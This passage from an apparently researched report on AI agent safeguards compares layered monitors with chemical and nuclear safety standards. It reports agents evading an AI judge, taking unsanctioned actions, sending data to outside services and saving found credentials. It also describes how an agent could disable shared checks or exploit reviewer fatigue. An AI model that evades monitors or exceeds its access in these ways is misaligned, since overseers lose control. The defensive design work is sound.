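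The testers had switched off many of the monitors that normally run, so the incidents do not allow a fair comparison between boundaries and monitors. OpenAI reports that the AI reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Such results come from replaying old records, so they do not show how the agents would have adapted after being blocked. In Anthropic's limited replays, Mythos 5 often tried to work around its judge, though only in fairly simple ways.

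### What the public record leaves out

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations whose safeguards failed. Even METR's investigation depended on the cooperation of OpenAI, which set the period METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. That period excluded the first message board in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings.

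METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including which safeguards were active at the time, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four Claude incidents is broader, lasting an initial eight weeks and including access to transcripts from outside the incident period.

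As with cloud outages, companies rarely report the failures their safeguards contained. The first three Anthropic incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. The two rates are not comparable, because AISI gave every agent internet access and Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained it. Neither rate measures how many agents tried to cross a closed boundary and failed.

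Anthropic has published one partial report of successful containment. It reviewed recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox software and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

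## How independent layers are specified, built and tested

Operators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors have long had to show that their safeguards are in place and separate. Standards bodies and regulators give credit for a second safeguard only after the operator shows that whatever disables one will leave the other working.

### How chemical plants count layers

A chemical plant has an ordinary control system that keeps temperatures and pressures in range, and often a separate safety system that shuts the process down in an emergency. IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for such safety systems. Under its first edition (IEC, 2003), an owner can claim that the ordinary control system reduces a risk by a factor of ten or more only if the owner builds it to the stricter requirements for safety systems. The owner also has to assess whether one cause could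 disable several layers. For example, the same material might plug both a relief valve and the safety system's sensors.

The second edition of IEC 61511 also lets an owner count at most two layers from ordinary control systems against one hazardous event, and only one if such a system caused the problem (Derbyshire, 2016, *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*). Owners must set a maximum time that a safety system may be out of action for repair or testing, and keep the plant safe by other means until it is back in service.

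Many engineers use a simple method, layers of protection analysis, which gives each independent layer credit for reducing the risk. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a safety consultancy, explains that a layer must be effective, independent and auditable, meaning someone can periodically check that it still works. If one cause can disable several layers, the engineer should take credit for only one of them. Whether a layer counts also depends on the hazard. For example, an operator's check may count against a broken pump, but not against a mistake by the same operator.

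Under the chemical industry's rule, the coding agent's six layers count as one, because a single administrator account can disable them all. In the earlier invented example, the judge, the guard model and the policy engine each missed 10% of attempts to delete a production database. Multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.1%, the cut-set analysis gave 0.8%, and the chemical industry's rule gives 10%. The rule is crude, but it doesn't require an estimate of how often intruders obtain the administrator's password.

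### How nuclear regulators treat a shared defect

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides the staff who review digital control systems, where a hidden design defect can make identical backups fail together. The NRC believes that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are. Reviewers therefore expect the plant's owner to assume the failure happens, then show that the design prevents it, that the plant can cope with it, or that it adds no significant risk.

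An owner can rule out a shared defect by using diverse equipment, but only if each part can perform the safety function alone. The parts also must not share power supplies, memory or communications modules whose failure would stop that function, or engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. A company could easily overlook the condition on shared tools if one deployment system installs both its guard model and its policy engine's rules.

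Testing is another way to rule out a defect, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A permission check with ten yes-or-no inputs and no memory has 1,024 combinations, which a computer can test almost instantly. A language model judge that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible inputs. Exhaustive testing could therefore rule out defects in a small rule-based check but not in a language model.

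The NRC also asks reviewers to consider failures that produce misleading signals. If only part of an emergency cooling system starts but the display shows that all of it has, operators may take longer to respond than if none of it had started. An agent's network proxy could mislead operators in the same way by showing as active when its allowlist is empty.

Nuclear power and the process industries both call for a manual control that still works when the automatic ones fail. The NRC expects control rooms to have displays and switches that a defect in the automatic controls is unlikely to disable, or an equally safe alternative. IEC 61511 normally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that bypasses the safety system's computer. After the safety system stops the process, the process must normally stay stopped until someone resets it.

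### Independent people and independent models

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, describes three kinds of independence for the people who do the verification. Technical independence means that they did not help build the system. Managerial independence means that they answer to different managers than the developers do and choose their own methods. Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control their budget. The 2012 edition defines independent verification in an informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements (IEEE, 2012).

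The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, similarly warns that when a product combines control and safety functions, the same team may end up engineering and maintaining both. It recommends separate teams, documents and procedures.

These arrangements protect verifiers from pressure and from the developer's habits, but not from the blind spots of a shared AI model. Ghanem therefore argues that companies should measure independence for each pair of checks instead of inferring it from an organisation chart. Human reviewers also stop being an independent check on an AI system if they read its verdict before forming their own opinion.

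### Rules that assume no attacker

The rules about shared components apply to AI agents with little change, but some of the credit they allow for safeguards does not. Unlike a blocked pipe or a faulty plant controller, an AI agent may study a safeguard and look for a way around it. IEC 61511 allows an ordinary control system to be counted as one layer of protection even when such a system caused the problem. That gives too much credit to a check inside an AI agent's own program, because the agent that creates the danger may be able to disable the check.

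The NRC's guidance covers accidental design defects. When reviewers apply it to security features, they check only that those features do not make the safety system less reliable. The second edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment, but Derbyshire notes that it sets no requirements for building and maintaining the defences. According to Primatech, the Center for Chemical Process Safety's criteria for an independent layer go further by including both protection against physical and cyber attacks and a formal process for approving changes.

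Periodic testing also gives less assurance against an attacker. A plant that tests a valve every year can estimate how long a random fault might go unnoticed, but an intruder can wait until the day after the test to disable the valve.

### Two published agent designs

Microsoft's August 2026 account of its Azure SRE Agent is among the more detailed public descriptions of a layered design. The agent investigates faults in customers' cloud systems and can repair them. Microsoft moved the controls out of the agent's reach after several incidents, some of which came from reasonable attempts to help. In one, the agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.

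Blocking unfamiliar destinations would prevent that upload, but a credential could still be stolen through an approved site such as GitHub. Microsoft therefore keeps real credentials out of the agent's sandbox. When a program in the sandbox requests one, it receives a placeholder that only the outbound proxy can exchange for the real credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A placeholder for updating one code repository does not work for another repository on the same site.

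This doesn't protect secrets that the agent finds in ordinary data. The agent once found a credential in a customer's repository and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is now testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model reads them.

The agent can read data without approval, but a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft wants to let low-risk changes proceed automatically. It is building a separate guard that checks the operation, its target and whether the evidence is current. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of the design.

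Much also depends on the customer's settings. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent with a broad role can manage everything in a group of cloud resources and, with approval, assign new roles. When the agent works in Google's cloud, Microsoft explains, customers can see its activity in their existing audit logs, and Google's own identity system determines its access. Microsoft's software therefore can't grant the agent extra access there.

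Google's 2025 paper on agent security describes a similar combination of fixed policies and model-based defences. In both designs, the fixed part limits what the agent can do, while models handle judgements that are hard to write as rules.

These are mainly design claims. Microsoft reports two recently closed gaps. In one, the agent could perform a blocked action through a different tool. In the other, an outside tool server could expand what it offered, undetected, after Microsoft had approved it. These disclosures are useful, but Microsoft gives no miss rates, false alarm rates or counts of joint failures. Anthropic has published miss rates for its AI judge, but they cover only that layer.

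A published design can also differ from what customers run. The unrestricted default mentioned earlier comes from an older version of Microsoft's documentation, while the August account describes a sandbox that blocks outbound connections by default.

### What the six layers share

The coding agent's company can start by listing what each layer depends on. Suppose that administrators sign in to every layer through the identity provider, that the judge comes from the same vendor as the agent's model, and that one engineer wrote the policy text, the rules and the list of destinations.

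| Layer | Agent's host | Shared administrator | Identity provider | Log pipeline | Agent's model vendor | Same rule author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | yes | yes | sign-in | records only | yes | no |
| Guard model | yes | yes | sign-in | records only | no | yes |
| Anomaly detector | yes | yes | sign-in | essential | no | no |
| Policy engine | yes | yes | sign-in | records only | no | yes |
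| Network allowlist | yes | yes | sign-in | records only | no | yes |
| Identity provider | no | yes | itself | records only | no | no |

"Sign-in" means anyone who takes over the identity provider can reach the layer's settings. "Records only" means the layer still works without the log pipeline but leaves no evidence of its decisions. The administrator and identity provider can each disable all six layers, and the agent's host can disable five. Adding a second AI judge to the table would not remove any of these dependencies.

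### Five changes to the example

1. **Move enforcement off the agent's host.** The policy engine and the network proxy each get their own machine, and the judge's program, the guard model and the anomaly detector share a third. Databases reject any call that the policy engine hasn't signed, and the network gives the agent no route except through the proxy. An agent that takes over its own machine then controls none of its safeguards.

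2. **Separate the administrators.** Different people manage the identity provider, the policy engine and the logs, and no account can change more than one of them. A second person approves each change to the rules. Following the NRC's condition on shared tools, the policy engine and the guard model also have separate deployment systems.

3. **Copy the logs to a store that the agent can't alter.** The proxy, the policy engine and the databases send their records directly to storage that accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions for a fixed period. The records should not pass through the agent's host, because the agent could falsify them before the store received them.

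4. **Create emergency access outside the normal identity provider.** The company keeps two hardware keys in separate safes, and staff need both to open an emergency account. Any use of the account triggers an alarm. Staff also have to practise using the keys.

5. **Add a stop mechanism that needs none of the monitors.** A switch suspends the agent's virtual machine and makes the databases refuse its credentials. It works without the judge, the proxy, the identity provider or the logs, and the agent stays stopped until a person resets it. Suspending the machine alone would not be enough, because jobs that the agent had started elsewhere could continue.

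The company could also make the stop automatic. The NRC mentions a watchdog timer, a simple device that puts equipment into a safe state if the main system stops sending signals. A similar timer could suspend the agent unless the policy engine signaled every minute that it was working. The agent would then fail closed, but each brief fault in the policy engine would interrupt the agent's work.

Several overlaps remain. All the machines run in one company's cloud, so an intruder with the top-level cloud account could reach most of them. The judge and the agent come from one vendor. The guard model and the policy engine follow the same policy text, although a short list of forbidden actions written by a different author would reduce that problem. An ambiguous request can confuse both the judge and the guard model, and a highly capable agent might find flaws in several machines.

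A second cloud provider would remove the first overlap but give the company another set of accounts and network links to protect. For most companies, closely guarding the top-level account is probably a better first step.

### Switching off each shared component

A dependency table records what engineers believe about a system, and a fault-injection test can show whether they are right. Testers build a copy of the system with harmless targets, such as a dummy production database. A script then attempts the same forbidden actions in every run, because a live agent might behave differently each time. The testers break one component, repeat the actions and record which ones get through.

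| Fault | Result the redesigned stack should give | Sign of a hidden dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Testers control the agent's host | the policy engine, proxy and databases still refuse forbidden actions | a safeguard stops or changes its rules |
| The identity provider is down | existing access expires, and staff can use the emergency account | the emergency account needs the normal login |
| The log pipeline is down | staff receive an alarm, and risky actions pause | the agent continues without records |
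| The judge's vendor is unavailable | actions that need the judge wait | the system treats no answer as approval |
| The policy engine's rule file is empty | the engine refuses everything | the engine allows everything |
| Testers hold one administrator's password | only that administrator's layer changes | other layers change too |

Some test faults should leave the component running but producing wrong results. Past outages involved duplicate data, blank fields and scores of zero, which a tester would not reproduce by turning off a machine. Testers should also try slow answers and outdated rules. During every fault, someone should press the stop switch and measure how long the agent takes to stop.

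If one fault alone lets a forbidden action through, that fault is a single-member cut set for the action. Testing the table's six faults singly and in all 15 pairs takes 21 runs, few enough to automate.

### Measuring the assembled stack

To measure how often working layers miss the same harmful action, which outage tests don't show, the company needs to run labelled actions past every layer, as Yang did, even if another layer has already blocked them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that it also needs to test the assembled stack end to end and repeat the attacks with no safeguards.

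The people who write the rules should not see all the test actions, because they may then fix those particular cases and leave similar ones uncovered. Testers who adapt their attacks to the stack's responses provide a separate check.

The company should repeat the measurement after every change to a model, prompt or rule, preferably on the same actions. If the stack misses 1% of harmful actions, a fresh sample of 1,000 harmful actions would contain 10 misses on average, but anywhere from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. The company therefore couldn't tell from a new sample whether the rate had risen to 1.5%. If it reruns the old sample, staff can read each action that the previous version stopped and the new one missed. AI judges don't always give the same answer twice, so staff should repeat those cases before concluding that the change caused the misses.

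A vendor may also switch models without notice, as happened to Yang. Running a small test each day and recording which model version produced each verdict would help the company detect the switch.

### How much a human reviewer can add

Many companies rely on people as the final layer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific problems.

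Human attention is also limited. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to classify. Three simulated reviewers, each a language model with a different attitude to risk, classified the actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. The cautious reviewer classified 45 as safe and the pragmatic one 87. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

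Turan then modelled what happens when a reviewer gets tired. Let C be the number of reviews that a person can do reliably. After l reviews, the chance of a correct decision is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

With a C of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Each further review adds two percentage points to the chance of an error, up to 80%. In this simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent everything to the reviewer. The best policy sent only 64% of actions, and 42% of dangerous actions got through. With a C of 50, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent everything, and 22% got through under the best policy.

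An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. If a cautious guard refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions produce 44 reviews, and the malicious action has about a 40% chance of approval. A guard that refers 26% produces only 13 reviews, so the reviewer is still alert and rejects the malicious action. With 250 routine actions, however, the guard that refers 26% produces 65 reviews, and the attack succeeds 80% of the time.

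These results follow from the formula, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people. The simulated reviewer never recovers during the session and is perfect when fresh. The study of 36 people makes that initial perfection doubtful. Breaks or additional reviewers would change the numbers. The simulation supports the general point that a reviewer's miss rate can depend on how many actions the other layers refer, but a company can't use it to find the right referral rate.

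*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends secretly adding known bad actions to the review queue to measure how often human reviewers miss them. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, the best estimate of the miss rate is 25%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The paper also recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, it recommends slowing the agents, pausing less important ones or adding reviewers.

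For the coding agent, the company could reserve human review for irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database. The reviewer should see the database's name and contents as the cloud provider reports them, because the agent's description may be wrong. The reviewer should also decide before seeing the judge's verdict. Under IEC 61511, when operators must deal with a fault themselves, the alarm that alerts them counts as part of the safety system and must be independent of the ordinary controls. By the same reasoning, the approval screen should not run on the agent's host.

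### Delay, false alarms and complexity

Additional layers slow the agent down. Suppose the policy engine takes 0.01 seconds to check an action, the guard model 0.3 seconds and the judge 2 seconds. The checks would add 7.7 minutes to a task with 200 actions if they ran one after another, and 6.7 minutes if they ran at the same time. A cascade that sent the judge only the doubtful actions would save more time but miss some more harmful actions.

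False alarms accumulate over a task in the same way. If one layer wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless actions, and its errors are unrelated from one action to the next, it interrupts 63% of 200-action tasks at least once. Adding a second layer with the same error pattern raises this to 87% if its errors are also unrelated to the first layer's. People who face so many interruptions may start to approve everything.

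Each layer also needs updates, credentials and tests, and it can interact unexpectedly with the others. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many of the worst recent failures in complex systems came from components that worked as specified but interacted badly. They argue that engineers must design the layers together. A self-driving car, for instance, may have to avoid its best manoeuvre because it would trigger the emergency brakes. An agent's safeguards can have similar side effects. In Ray's experiment, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was present.

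Critics of layering also worry about false confidence, since each team may take less care if it expects another layer to catch its mistakes. Anthropic's reliance on a supposedly sealed test environment is partly an example. They add that several weak layers may cost as much as one strong barrier and protect less well against a skilled attacker.

The objection is strongest against adding more layers of the same kind. It is weaker against the redesign, which mostly separates existing layers, though the extra machines and keys add complexity. Nuclear plants offer a way to limit the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three levels: ordinary controls, a system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a thoroughly verified shutdown system. The safety case rests on the shutdown system, not on the middle level, which is useful because it makes disruptive shutdowns rarer. An AI judge could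 serve as the middle level by stopping most bad actions before they reach a simple, well-tested gate.

Companies can also remove layers. A layer is probably not worth keeping if the stack performs equally well with it switched off, both on the labelled actions and during the outage tests. In the running example, the guard model is the first candidate for removal, because it shares its policy text with the policy engine and is likely to misjudge the same ambiguous requests as the judge. The company should keep it if the tests show that it catches harmful actions the other layers miss, or that it can take over when the judge's vendor is unavailable.
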